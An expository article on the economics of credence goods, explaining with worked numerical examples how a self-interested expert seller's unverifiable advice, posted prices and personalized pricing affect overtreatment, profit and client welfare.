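# Expert sellers who set the prices and give the advice: profit and client welfare in credence goods markets

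## What is a credence good, and what does the expert seller control?

A credence good is a product or service whose buyer cannot tell, even after using it, whether it was the one she needed. Car repair is the standard example. If a mechanic replaces the engine and the car runs again, the owner still does not know whether a small adjustment would have fixed it. Similarly, a patient who recovers after an expensive treatment cannot tell whether a cheaper one would have cured her. Financial products can also be credence goods. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Information transmission in monopolistic credence goods markets*, point out that an investor who knows little about finance may be unable to judge whether a product suited her even after seeing its returns. In all these markets, the person who knows what the buyer needs is usually also the seller, and he often sets the price.

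*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good", extending a classification that the economist Phillip Nelson had published three years earlier. Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before she pays (a shirt), from experience goods, which she can judge only by using them (a restaurant meal). She can't judge a credence good even by using it. A single purchase can combine all three kinds. A visitor to an unfamiliar city can see that a taxi is clean before she gets in, and she finds out on the way whether the driver brakes too hard, but she may never learn whether he took the shortest route.

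Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, trace fraud in these markets to the combination of the seller's greater expertise and the savings from having one firm do both the diagnosis and the repair. A mechanic who has already taken the engine apart to find the fault has an advantage over anyone who would have to start again. Without those savings, a customer could buy the diagnosis from someone with no stake in the repair and then shop around. Darby and Karni (1973) argued that even competing sellers would tend to prescribe more than their customers needed. Chiu and Karni concede that the 1973 article lacked the formal structure to take the idea much further. Later economists have mostly used game theory to supply that structure.

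### Overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging

According to Chiu and Karni, a customer can usually judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve her problem, but she cannot judge whether it was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) make the same point by counting cases in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a survey that rebuilds much of the earlier literature in one model. If a problem can be minor or serious and a treatment can be minor or major, there are four combinations of what the customer needs and what she gets, and her problem is solved in three of them. She learns what she needed and what she got only in the fourth, when she has a serious problem and receives the minor treatment.

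That case is undertreatment. Overtreatment is the sale of the major treatment for a minor problem. It cures the customer, but the extra work costs more than it is worth to her. In overcharging, the customer needs and gets the minor treatment, but the seller bills her for the major one. No work is wasted, and money moves from the customer to the seller, although Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that overcharging does damage in the long run if people who have paid inflated bills put off their next repair or check-up.

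What the customer can check determines which of these a dishonest seller will try. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of a garage. If the customer pays only when the car works and cannot see what the garage did to it, the profitable fraud is to make the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one. Making the expensive repair would raise the garage's costs without raising the bill. If the customer asks for the replaced parts, she can see which repair she got, so the garage can no longer bill her for work it did not do. But it may well do unnecessary work if the expensive repair carries the higher margin (the price minus the seller's cost of providing the treatment), because the old part does not show her whether it needed replacing. Bester and Dahm (2014), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, likewise stress that a consumer may know which service he received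 and still not know whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

### The order of moves

Hu and Lei study a market with one seller and one client. Their general model allows any number of problems and an equal number of treatments. The version with two of each, which Hu and Lei (2023) also use in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, is easier to follow and contains most of the difficulties.

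Suppose, for example, that an untreated minor problem costs the client 10 and an untreated serious one costs her 30. The minor treatment costs the seller 4 to provide and cures only the minor problem, while the major treatment costs him 12 and cures both. The client knows that she has a problem and that it is serious with probability *q*, but she doesn't know which problem she has.

Curing a minor problem with the minor treatment therefore creates a surplus of 10 − 4 = 6 for the client and the seller to share, and curing a serious problem with the major treatment creates 30 − 12 = 18. Using the major treatment on a minor problem costs 12 to prevent a loss of 10, which is worse than not treating the client at all. Using the minor treatment on a serious problem costs 4 and doesn't prevent any of the loss.

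The game then runs as follows.

1. The seller posts a price list, with a price *p*₁ for the minor treatment and *p*₂ for the major one.
2. The client visits, and the seller learns which problem she has. The diagnosis costs him nothing and he never gets it wrong.
3. The seller sends the client a message, which in practice means a recommendation.
4. The client buys the minor treatment, the major treatment or nothing.
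5. Both receive their payoffs.

The seller posts his prices before he has seen the client, so she cannot learn anything about her problem from them. But if she knows his costs, she can subtract them from the prices and see which sale he would prefer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call it "obviously a very strong assumption" that customers know these costs, but they keep it because all the models they want to reproduce need it. They are right to flag it, since few car owners have any idea what a gearbox costs the garage.

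The message in the third step is what game theorists call cheap talk: it costs nothing to send, the client cannot verify it, and it binds nobody. The seller can describe a minor problem as a serious one and pay no penalty for it. The payoffs in the example are these:

| | Client buys nothing | Client buys the minor treatment | Client buys the major treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor problem | Client −10, seller 0 | Client −*p*₁, seller *p*₁ − 4 | Client −*p*₂, seller *p*₂ − 12 |
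| Serious problem | Client −30, seller 0 | Client −*p*₁ − 30, seller *p*₁ − 4 | Client −*p*₂, seller *p*₂ − 12 |

In each column, the seller's payoff is the same in both rows. So once he has posted his prices, he cares only about what the client buys, not about what is wrong with her. This description of a mechanic or a doctor leaves out conscience, professional pride and the hope of repeat business, but it isolates the question of whether advice from a purely self-interested seller can be worth anything.

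### What the client can check and what she may choose

In the example so far, the client gets the treatment she pays for and is free to choose any treatment. Neither is true in every market, and economists now describe the differences using terms from Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey.

Verifiability means that the client can observe, and if necessary prove, which treatment she received. This rules out overcharging, because a seller who provided the minor treatment cannot charge for the major one. Liability means that the seller must provide a treatment that cures the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that every model in their survey assumed exactly one of the two, openly or tacitly. This explains much of the disagreement in the older literature, because authors who assumed liability studied overcharging, while those who assumed verifiability studied sellers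 who provide the wrong treatment.

The client's freedom to choose varies too. Under free choice, she may buy any treatment on the list, whatever the seller recommended. Under an accept-or-refuse rule, she can take the recommended treatment or go without. Under commitment, she agrees before the diagnosis to accept whatever the seller recommends. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use commitment as a shortcut for markets in which a second diagnosis would be so expensive that client and seller are stuck with each other after the first.

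Most earlier work used one of the two restrictive rules. Hu and Lei accept that such rules suit medicine, since patients in many countries cannot prescribe for themselves, but argue that they misdescribe several other markets. An investor whose adviser urges her to take more risk can still choose the cautious portfolio, and a taxi passenger can insist on her own route. Hu and Lei also count car repair as free choice, though a mechanic could presumably refuse a job he thought pointless.

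The main model assumes verifiability and free choice. It does not include liability, which would be hard to combine with free choice because a client who can buy the minor treatment against all advice cannot then hold the seller responsible if it fails. Verifiability rules out overcharging, so the remaining risk is that the client gets the wrong treatment or none.

### Beliefs and equilibrium

Since the seller cannot force a sale, all he can do after posting his prices is to change the client's mind about how likely each problem is. Her probabilities before she hears the advice are her prior, and her probabilities afterwards are her posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. If *q* is the prior probability of a serious problem, then after a given message the posterior is

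*q* × P(message | serious) ÷ [*q* × P(message | serious) + (1 − *q*) × P(message | minor)],

where P(message | serious) is the chance that the seller sends this message when the problem is serious, and likewise for minor.

Suppose a seller has 100 clients and the prior probability of a serious problem is 0.2, so 20 clients have a serious problem and 80 have a minor one. He recommends the major treatment to all 20 serious cases and to 20 of the minor ones. Half of the 40 clients who hear "major" have a serious problem, so each of them should raise her probability of having one from 0.2 to 0.5. None of the 60 who hear "minor" has a serious problem, so their probability drops to zero. The average posterior across all 100 clients is still 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0). As long as clients understand how the seller gives advice, this average always equals the prior, so he can frighten some clients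 only by reassuring others.

Clients understand it because the solution concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, requires behaviour and beliefs to be consistent. The client's beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule applied to what the seller does. She must buy whatever is best for her given those beliefs and the posted prices. The seller must send a message that earns him the most, given how she will react.

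The last condition fails easily, as the crowd of 100 shows. Suppose the posted prices are 10 for the minor treatment and 20 for the major one. A client who hears "major" and believes it expects to lose 20 if she goes untreated (half of 10 plus half of 30), so she is just willing to pay 20. The seller's margin is 8 on the major treatment and 6 on the minor one, so he earns more by saying "major" to everyone. But then the word carries no information, and the client's probability of having the major problem returns to 0.2. She now expects to lose only 14 without treatment and will not pay 20. This pattern of advice is therefore not part of an equilibrium at these prices.

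Bayes' rule doesn't determine what a client should believe after a message that the seller never sends in equilibrium, since applying it would mean dividing by zero. Hu and Lei assume that a client who hears such a message becomes certain that she has the problem with the smallest surplus, here the minor one. The most the seller could earn by sending it is then 6, and they show that this is never enough to make him do so.

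A price list can also have several equilibria. There is always one in which the client ignores the seller's advice and the seller, knowing this, might as well give it at random. Hu and Lei assume that for every price list the two play the equilibrium that is best for the seller, and that he then posts the list with the highest expected profit. Nothing in the game guarantees that a real seller and client would reach that equilibrium, so the resulting profit is best read as the most he could hope for. Dulleck and Kerschbamer instead assume that a seller who earns the same from either treatment provides the right one, a small degree of honesty that Hu and Lei do not assume.

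### Prices and profit at a given belief

If a client's belief were fixed at *q*, then without treatment she would expect to lose 10 with probability 1 − *q* and 30 with probability *q*, an average of 10 + 20*q*. The major treatment removes this entire loss, so she would pay at most 10 + 20*q* for it. The minor treatment helps only if the problem is minor, so it saves her 10 with probability 1 − *q*, and she would pay at most 10(1 − *q*).

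These are the monopoly prices at the belief *q*. At its monopoly price, each treatment leaves the client exactly as well off as no treatment. As she becomes more worried that her problem is serious, she will pay more for the major treatment and less for the minor one, because she thinks the minor one is less likely to fix it.

After subtracting his costs, the seller earns a margin of 10(1 − *q*) − 4 = 6 − 10*q* on the minor treatment and 10 + 20*q* − 12 = 20*q* − 2 on the major one. The client buys at most one treatment, so a seller who could set his prices for this belief alone would sell the one with the higher margin, or neither if both lose money. His profit function is the largest of 0, 6 − 10*q* and 20*q* − 2.

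| Belief *q* | Monopoly price, minor | Margin, minor | Monopoly price, major | Margin, major | Profit function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 | −2 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 4/15 (about 0.27) | 7.33 | 3.33 | 15.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 | 30 | 18 | 18 |

Profit starts at 6 when the client is sure that her problem is minor, falls to about 3.33 where the two margins are equal, and then rises to 18. With these numbers, the seller can always sell at least one of the treatments at a profit. Hu and Lei's condition implies that if the loss from an untreated serious problem were below about 13.3 instead of 30, there would be a middle range of beliefs at which the seller could not sell either treatment at a profit.

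The profit function dips in the middle because a client who is unsure gets the same treatment whatever her problem turns out to be, and sometimes it is the wrong one. If every client got the right treatment, the total surplus would average 6(1 − *q*) + 18*q*, or 6 + 12*q*. At *q* = 0.5 that is 12, while profit is only 8. The difference of 4 is the cost of overtreatment, since half of the clients have a minor problem and the major treatment costs 8 more to provide than the one they needed. When the seller sells the minor treatment to everybody, the shortfall is 22*q*, because each serious case forgoes a surplus of 18 and the useless treatment costs another 4 to provide.

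The profit function describes a seller who can fit his prices to one particular belief. In the game above he cannot do that, because he posts his price list before he gives advice, and that advice may leave different clients with different beliefs. This is uniform pricing, in which every client faces the same list, posted in advance. Under discriminatory, or personalized, pricing, the seller first diagnoses the problem and gives his advice, then quotes a price that depends on the client's resulting belief. A client he has just alarmed can get a different quote from one he has just reassured. Hu and Lei prove that in their model a well-chosen posted list can earn the seller just as much as personalized quotes.

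## How much can the seller earn from a given price list when his advice cannot be verified?

Suppose the seller has posted prices of 10 for the minor treatment and 22 for the major one, and can no longer change them. The treatments cost him 4 and 12, so he earns a margin of 6 on the minor one, 10 on the major one and nothing when a client leaves. Economists call his preferences state-independent because his payoff depends only on what the client buys and not on the "state", the fact known only to him.

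In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) worked out the most that someone with state-independent preferences can gain from giving unverifiable advice. Their examples include salespeople on commission, politicians who want to get elected and lawyers who want favourable rulings. Once a credence goods seller has posted his prices, his preferences are also state-independent, so Hu and Lei can apply the result to him directly.

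### Why every message must earn the seller the same

At these prices, a client will buy the minor treatment only if she is certain that her problem is minor. Even then she is indifferent between buying and not buying, but she buys in the equilibrium that is best for the seller. The most she will pay for the major treatment is 10 + 20*q*, which reaches the price of 22 when her belief *q* is 0.6. A client whose belief is strictly between 0 and 0.6 therefore buys nothing. The prior of 0.2 is in this range, so the seller earns nothing if his advice is uninformative.

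Honest advice would earn the seller much more if clients believed it. Those who heard "minor" would pay 10, and those who heard "major" would pay 22 to avoid a loss of 30. With 80% of problems minor, his margin would average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8. But he would earn 10 instead of 6 by lying to a client with a minor problem, so honest advice fails for the same reason as it did at prices of 10 and 20. On any price list where one treatment has the higher margin and clients would always accept it on his recommendation, he would recommend it to everyone, so they ignore his advice.

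The seller's advice is informative only if he is willing to say "minor" to some clients and "major" to others. His ranking of the two messages does not depend on the client's problem, so he will use both only if they earn him the same amount. This indifference condition limits how much he can earn.

The client can make the two messages equally profitable by sometimes refusing. If she buys the major treatment with probability 0.6 after hearing "major", that message earns the seller 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, the same as "minor". (The probability can also be read as the share of a large group of clients who accept.) She will leave the decision to chance only if buying and refusing are equally good for her, which at a price of 22 requires her belief to be exactly 0.6. The seller therefore has to exaggerate just often enough that hearing "major" brings her belief to 0.6.

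### Splitting the prior

The client's posteriors average back to her prior whatever pattern of advice the seller follows. Hu and Lei call any set of posteriors that can average to the prior a splitting of the prior, and each splitting results from some pattern of advice. This makes the problem much easier, because one can first find the most profitable posteriors and then work out which advice produces them.

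With two posteriors, *a* below the prior *q* and *b* above it, the share of clients who end up at *b* must be (*q* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*). To split 0.2 into 0 and 0.6, the seller must say "major" to a third of his clients. If he has 30 clients, 6 with a serious problem and 24 with a minor one, he says "major" to all 6 serious cases and to 4 of the minor ones, picked at random. Of the 10 clients who hear "major", 6 have a serious problem, so their belief is 0.6. The other 20 hear "minor" and can be certain that their problem is minor.

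All 20 buy the minor treatment, and on average 6 of the 10 buy the major one. The seller earns 20 × 6 + 6 × 10 = 180, or 6 per client. Some of the 4 who refuse will usually have a serious problem and go untreated.

The seller can't earn more than 6 from this price list. The client's posteriors must average 0.2, so at least one message has to leave the client with a belief of 0.2 or less. At such beliefs, the most the seller can earn is the margin of 6 on the minor treatment. No other message can earn him more, because he would then always send that message instead.

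### The quasiconcave and concave envelopes

The argument works for any price list. It starts from what the seller earns at each belief if he gives no further advice. With prices of 10 and 22, he earns 6 at a belief of 0, nothing between 0 and 0.6, and 10 from 0.6 upwards. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that his best payoff under cheap talk is the quasiconcave envelope of this function. A function is quasiconcave if its value at any point between two others is at least the smaller of the values at those two, so it can have no dip in the middle. The envelope is the lowest quasiconcave function that never falls below the original. It is easy to draw when there are only two possible problems. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023) give the recipe as "Fill up all valleys and look at the skyline" in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*.

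Lipnowski and Ravid's proof starts from advice that need not be credible. With honest advice at prices of 10 and 22, the less profitable message earns 6, so in their terms the advice "secures" a payoff of 6. It isn't an equilibrium, because "major" earns 10 and the seller would always say it. He can fix this by making "major" less informative. As he says it to more clients with minor problems, the belief it creates falls from 1 towards the prior, and at 0.6 the client becomes willing to refuse often enough to bring the message's earnings down to 6. Lipnowski and Ravid show that this fix always works, provided the secured payoff is at least what the seller would earn without advice. It can't help a message that earns too little, so his profit depends on how much he can make his least profitable message earn.

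*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who can commit, before he learns the facts, to a rule for what he will say in each case. For a mechanic, this might be a diagnostic protocol that he publishes in advance and cannot depart from. His messages no longer have to be equally profitable, because he cannot switch to the one that pays most. His best payoff is given by the concave envelope, the lowest function that is nowhere below the original and whose value between any two points is at least the weighted average of its values at those points. With commitment he earns the average across his messages, rather than the minimum he would earn with cheap talk.

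In the example, a seller with commitment would use the same splitting into 0 and 0.6, but everyone who hears "major" can now buy because clients no longer have to keep him honest by refusing. He earns 10 from a third of his clients and 6 from the rest, an average of about 7.33. This requires him to keep saying "minor" to five out of six clients with minor problems, although lying would earn him 4 more each time.

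| Belief *q* | What she buys at prices of 10 and 22 | Seller's payoff without further advice | Best payoff under cheap talk | Best payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor treatment | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | Nothing | 0 | 6 | 7.33 |
| 0.4 | Nothing | 0 | 6 | 8.67 |
| 0.6 | Major treatment | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Major treatment | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a prior of 0.2, being able to commit is worth about 1.33 per client to the seller, and an arrangement that binds him only partly might earn him some of that. Lipnowski and Ravid show that such a gap is normal. With finitely many states and actions, a sender at almost any prior either already gets his highest possible payoff or would strictly gain from commitment.

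Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt, so she convicts only if the evidence raises this to at least 0.5. With commitment, the prosecutor can move her belief to either 0 or 0.5 and win 60% of cases. With cheap talk he wins none, because he gets nothing from an acquittal and would never send a message that led to one if another message gave him a better chance of conviction. The mechanic does better than the prosecutor because he has something to sell to the client he reassures. Lipnowski and Ravid find the same contrast in their leading example, a think tank that advises a lawmaker. If there is only one reform to promote, neither the think tank nor the lawmaker gains from the advice. With two reforms, the think tank can gain even though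 it prefers one of them.

### Equal margins

There is a simpler way to satisfy the indifference condition, which is to build it into the prices. If the seller lowers the price of the major treatment from 22 to 18, his margin is 6 on either treatment. He then has no reason to mislead anyone, and honest advice is an equilibrium. Clients who hear "minor" pay 10, clients who hear "major" pay 18, nobody needs to refuse, and the seller again earns 6 per client. Commitment would add nothing here, since no sale on this list can earn more than 6. (Which list he should have posted in the first place is a separate problem.)

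This is the logic behind much of the older work on credence goods with verifiable treatments, including Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey. According to Hu and Lei, that work concentrated on the honest equilibrium, but equal margins allow many other equilibria. At a price of 18, the client buys the major treatment at any belief of 0.4 or more. The seller could therefore recommend it to 9 of the 24 clients with minor problems as well as to the 6 with serious ones. These 15 clients would have a belief of 0.4 and would just be willing to buy. The seller would earn 6 from every client whether he lied or told the truth, so he would have no financial reason to prefer either, but if he lied, 9 clients would get a treatment they did not need.

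Equal margins also let the seller give finer advice. With the major treatment at 22, the client randomizes only at a belief of exactly 0.6. If the seller had another message that left her more worried than that, she would always buy after hearing it and he would earn 10, so he would never send the others. With equal margins he can distinguish "probably serious" from "certainly serious", since both lead to the same sale at the same margin.

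### Is advice that rests on indifference fragile?

All of these equilibria require the seller to be exactly indifferent and the client to know it. Christoph Diehl and Christoph Kuzmics argued in 2021 that this requirement is too strong, using a model in which the receiver chooses from a continuous range of actions. Barton's *Robust Communication* (2025) extended their result to games with a finite number of actions, such as the choice between two treatments and none.

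Suppose the major treatment costs the seller about 12, but only he knows the exact figure. Prices are 10 and 22, clients who hear "major" accept with probability 0.6, and saying "minor" earns him 6. If his cost is 11.9, saying "major" earns him 0.6 × 10.1 = 6.06, so he says it to everyone. If his cost is 12.1, it earns him 5.94, so he says "minor" to everyone. Only a seller whose cost is exactly 12 would let his advice depend on the client's problem, and the probability of meeting him is zero. The client can therefore learn something about the seller's costs from his advice, but nothing about her car. A different acceptance probability would only change the cost at which he is indifferent. Barton proves that if the sender's preferences vary privately in this way, however slightly, and still don't depend on the state, no equilibrium exists in which advice changes what the receiver does.

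Equal margins offer no protection, because a client who does not know the exact costs cannot confirm that they are equal. A seller who earns 6.01 on one treatment and 6 on the other will always recommend the first. On either price list, the seller's profit at a prior of 0.2 would fall from 6 to zero.

Barton replies that real sellers usually care at least a little about their clients. Suppose the seller gives the client's payoff 1% of the weight he gives his own, and the prices are again 10 and 22. If her problem is minor, selling her the major treatment costs her an extra 12, which he counts as a loss of 0.12. She can make him indifferent between the two recommendations again by accepting the major treatment slightly more often, with probability 0.607 instead of 0.6. If her problem is serious, he now strictly prefers to say "major", because "minor" would lead her to pay for a treatment that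 does nothing. So he has to be indifferent only when the problem is minor, and the client's single acceptance probability is enough to make him so.

This version can still work when sellers' costs are partly secret. When the problem is minor, only sellers with unusually low costs for the major treatment recommend it. In equilibrium, the client accepts with a probability that leads a sixth of sellers to do so, which is the proportion needed to keep her belief at 0.6. When the problem is serious, all sellers recommend the major treatment, so the recommendation is still informative. With a weight of 1%, this works as long as the possible costs lie within a range of about 0.36, or 3% of the cost of the treatment.

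A slight conscience also gives the seller a reason to be honest when margins are equal. If clients accept whatever he recommends, he then strictly prefers to provide the right treatment. This makes Dulleck and Kerschbamer's assumption that an indifferent seller provides it seem fairly natural. But if his conscience has a weight of 1%, he starts to oversell once his margin on the major treatment exceeds the other by more than 0.08.

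Steg and colleagues ask a related question but let the receiver know the sender's preferences exactly. They call an equilibrium robust if almost the same equilibrium exists under whole ranges of slightly state-dependent preferences arbitrarily close to the original ones. In the think-tank example with two reforms, the think tank can get any payoff from 0 to 1 in equilibrium, but only 0 and 1 come from robust equilibria. When there are two states, however, Steg and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium always achieves the sender's best payoff, so the quasiconcave envelope still gives the correct maximum. They found no counterexample in the three-state games they examined, but they have no proof for that case.

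Uncertainty about what the client knows seems to do less harm. She might, for instance, have heard an engine noise that she has not mentioned. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, study receivers who have a little such private information. According to Steg and colleagues' summary, the sender's best equilibrium survives exactly when it is uninformative or sometimes reveals a state completely. The split into 0 and 0.6 therefore survives, because a client who hears "minor" knows for certain what is wrong.

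The replies have limits. Steg and colleagues also show that if an equilibrium had to survive every small change in the sender's preferences, he could earn no more than he would without communication. The direction of the change matters. Barton proves that if the seller were entirely self-interested except for a slight wish to see his clients do badly, they would do only what they would have done without his advice. Goodwill can also make advice less persuasive. In Barton's example, an insurance broker sells nested policies, each covering everything in the cheaper ones, and his advice may stop persuading anyone if he cares about the customer. A long list of treatments, each curing everything the cheaper ones cure, looks rather similar, so the reassuring result for two treatments may not hold for it.

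The objection is therefore strongest when the seller is wholly selfish, as the model literally assumes, and the client knows his margins only approximately. If he has some concern for her, a profit of 6 is a reasonable approximation, but only while that concern outweighs her uncertainty about his costs. If a car owner has no idea what a gearbox costs the garage, the mechanic would have to give her interests a weight of considerably more than 1% for the approximation to hold.

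## Does the seller earn more if he can quote each client a different price?

At a prior of 0.2, the seller earned 6 per client with prices of 10 and 22, and also with prices of 10 and 18. Another pair of posted prices might earn him more. So might dropping the price list and quoting each client a price after he has advised her.

Hu and Lei (2023), in *Irrelevance of personalized pricing under strategic market segmentation* (the later title of their paper on credence goods monopolies), prove that a seller who can personalize his prices earns no more than one who posts a single price list. In both cases, his highest possible profit is given by the quasiconcave envelope of the profit function, which is 6 at a prior of 0.2.

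### Why one list might seem too little

Personalized quotes can never earn the seller less than a single price list, because he can quote everyone the same prices. They also seem likely to earn him more. The profit function gives his profit when the prices fit the client's belief, and one list fits very few beliefs. With list prices of 10 and 18, a client who is certain her problem is serious pays 18 for a treatment worth 30 to her. A client whose belief is 0.2 buys nothing, although the seller could have sold her the minor treatment for 8, at a margin of 4.

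Firms that can tell their customers apart often gain by charging them different prices. Dubé and Misra (2017), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, used a pricing experiment to estimate that personalized prices would raise a firm's expected profit 19% above what the best single price would earn. But customers in such a setting differ in what they will pay before the firm tells them anything. Hu and Lei's clients all start with the same belief and face the same possible losses, so they differ only because of what the seller tells them. He has to be willing to tell them different things, and this requirement removes the gain from charging them different prices.

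At a prior of 0.2, personalized quotes can't earn the seller more than the 6 he already earns with list prices of 10 and 18. The argument that capped his profit at 6 with prices of 10 and 22 also applies here. At least one message has to leave the client with a belief of 0.2 or less, and the profit function never exceeds 6 in that range.

Suppose the seller quotes one client 18 and another 26 for the major treatment, and both buy it. The treatment costs him the same each time, so he earns 8 more from the second client and would rather give everyone the advice that led to the quote of 26. If clients always accept, he must therefore charge everyone the same price for a given treatment. If clients sometimes refuse the higher quote, their refusals can make him indifferent between the two quotes, but then the higher one earns him no more on average than the lower one.

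That leaves one price per treatment, which a list can match. But personalized quotes also let the seller keep a client from buying treatments meant for other clients by quoting her very high prices for them. With a posted list, she can buy any treatment at its listed price, so Hu and Lei also have to show that she would not want to switch to a treatment meant for someone else.

### The proof

The seller cannot earn more with a price list than with personalized quotes. A client never pays more for a treatment than it is worth to her, so under any list the seller earns at most the value of the profit function at her belief. By Lipnowski and Ravid's result, his best payoff under cheap talk depends on how much he can earn from his least profitable message, given the best choice of splitting. Raising the payoff at every belief cannot reduce that amount, so the envelope of the profit function is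 at least as high as the envelope for any list.

The harder part is to find a price list that earns as much as personalized quotes. If the seller can do no better than stay silent, all his clients keep the prior belief, and he can post the monopoly prices for that belief. Now suppose that advice can raise his profit above what he earns by staying silent, and let *v* be the highest profit he can earn with personalized quotes.

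By Lipnowski and Ravid's result, some splitting earns the seller at least *v* at every posterior. If some posteriors earn him more than *v*, he would send only the messages that lead to them. He can correct this by making those messages less informative, which moves their posteriors towards the prior. Profit changes continuously along the way and is below *v* at the prior, so it must equal *v* somewhere in between.

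In the example, honest advice leads to posteriors of 0 and 1, where the profit function is 6 and 18. As the seller says "major" to more clients with minor problems, the upper posterior falls and the most he can charge for the major treatment falls with it. At a posterior of 0.4 his margin on it is down to 6. He now has a splitting into 0 and 0.4, and both posteriors earn him 6. (When the price was stuck at 22, clients had to refuse some of the time to bring his earnings down to that level. Here a lower price does the same job.)

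The seller can also match each posterior with a different treatment. If two groups of clients buy the same treatment, he can merge them by giving both the same message. A monopoly price is an average of the losses that the treatment prevents, weighted by the client's probabilities. So if both groups would pay 22 for a treatment, the merged group would also pay 22, and the seller still earns *v*. Once he has merged all groups that buy the same treatment, he has at most one message per treatment and can just name the treatment he recommends.

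The seller then posts a price for each treatment he recommends, equal to its monopoly price at the posterior belief of the clients who are supposed to buy it. In the example, he posts 10 for the minor treatment, its monopoly price at a belief of 0, and 18 for the major one, its monopoly price at a belief of 0.4. If he never recommends a treatment, he sets its price higher than any client would pay.

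Would a client ignore his recommendation and buy something else on the list? Suppose that one who had heard "minor" valued the major treatment at 19. She would want to buy it at the posted price of 18. But then the seller could have quoted her 19 for it and earned a margin of 7, so the profit function at her belief would be at least 7. It is only 6, so she can't value the major treatment that highly. (She actually values it at 10.)

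The same reasoning works for any two treatments on a list of any length. Every recommended treatment has a margin of *v*. No client values another group's treatment above its posted price. If one did, the seller could earn more than *v* by selling it to her for what it was worth to her, but *v* is already the most he can earn given her belief.

Since every recommendation earns the seller *v*, he has no reason to change his advice either. The list therefore earns him as much as personalized quotes would.

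### The example at a prior of 0.2

The seller could already use the split into 0 and 0.4 with equal margins. Out of 30 clients, 15 hear "major", and 9 of those have only a minor problem.

| | Clients who hear "minor" | Clients who hear "major" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 15 | 15 |
| Belief that the problem is serious | 0 | 0.4 |
| Value of the minor treatment, posted at 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Value of the major treatment, posted at 18 | 10 | 18 |
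| What they buy | Minor treatment | Major treatment |
| Seller's margin | 6 | 6 |

Without advice he would earn 4 per client, so advice raises his profit by half. If he could quote each client a different price, he would still charge the reassured clients 10 and the alarmed ones 18, as on the list, because both groups already pay all that the treatment is worth to them at the time.

The seller would not earn more by telling the truth and quoting 30 to the clients with serious problems. If everyone believed him and accepted, he would earn 8.4 on average, the entire surplus available. But he would then say "major" to everyone, as with honest advice at prices of 10 and 22. Clients could stop him from lying by accepting the quote of 30 only a third of the time, but his average would then be back at 6.

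### A formula for two problems

The theorem also saves a lot of work. To find the best posted list directly, one would have to draw an envelope for every possible pair of prices and then compare them all. Hu and Lei's result allows one to find the best price for each belief first and draw a single envelope afterwards. In symbols, if *v*(*q*; *p*) is what a list *p* earns at the belief *q* without further advice, and "qcav" stands for the quasiconcave envelope, then

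max over *p* of qcav *v*(*q*; *p*) = qcav of max over *p* of *v*(*q*; *p*).

In general, the order of the two operations can change the answer. It doesn't here, because the seller can always build the list described in the proof.

With two problems, the answer is simple enough to write down. Let *l*₁ and *l*₂ be the losses from an untreated minor and serious problem, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the costs of the two treatments. Suppose, as in the example, that curing the serious problem creates the larger surplus. The threshold is then

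*q̂* = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) ÷ (*l*₂ − *l*₁),

and the seller's best profit is

- *l*₁ − *c*₁ if the prior *q* is at or below *q̂*;
- *l*₁ + *q*(*l*₂ − *l*₁) − *c*₂ if it is above *q̂*.

The threshold is the extra cost of the major treatment divided by the extra loss it can prevent. In the example it is (12 − 4) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.4. A client with this belief will pay 8 more for the major treatment than a client certain of a minor problem will pay for the minor one. The extra 8 equals the extra cost, so the seller earns 6 from either client.

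| Prior *q* | Best profit without advice | Prices posted | Share of clients who hear "major" | Best profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 and 18 | 25% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10 and 18 | 50% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 10 and 18 | 75% | 6 |
| 0.4 | 6 | Major treatment only, at 18 | 100% | 6 |
| 0.6 | 10 | Major treatment only, at 22 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | Major treatment only, at 26 | 100% | 14 |

When the prior is below 0.4, the seller can post the same price list whatever the prior is. He doesn't need to know it exactly, because honest advice also earns him 6 at these prices. Above 0.4, the price of the major treatment rises with the prior, and he gives every client the same advice, so it carries no information.

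The formula still applies even if the seller could not sell either treatment profitably at some beliefs. Suppose the major treatment costs him 24 and an untreated serious problem costs the client 32. At a belief of 0.62, she would pay at most 3.80 for the minor treatment and 23.64 for the major one, and each price is slightly below his cost. Without advice, he would sell nothing. With advice, he can split her belief into 0 and about 0.91, post prices of 10 and 30, and again earn 6 from every client.

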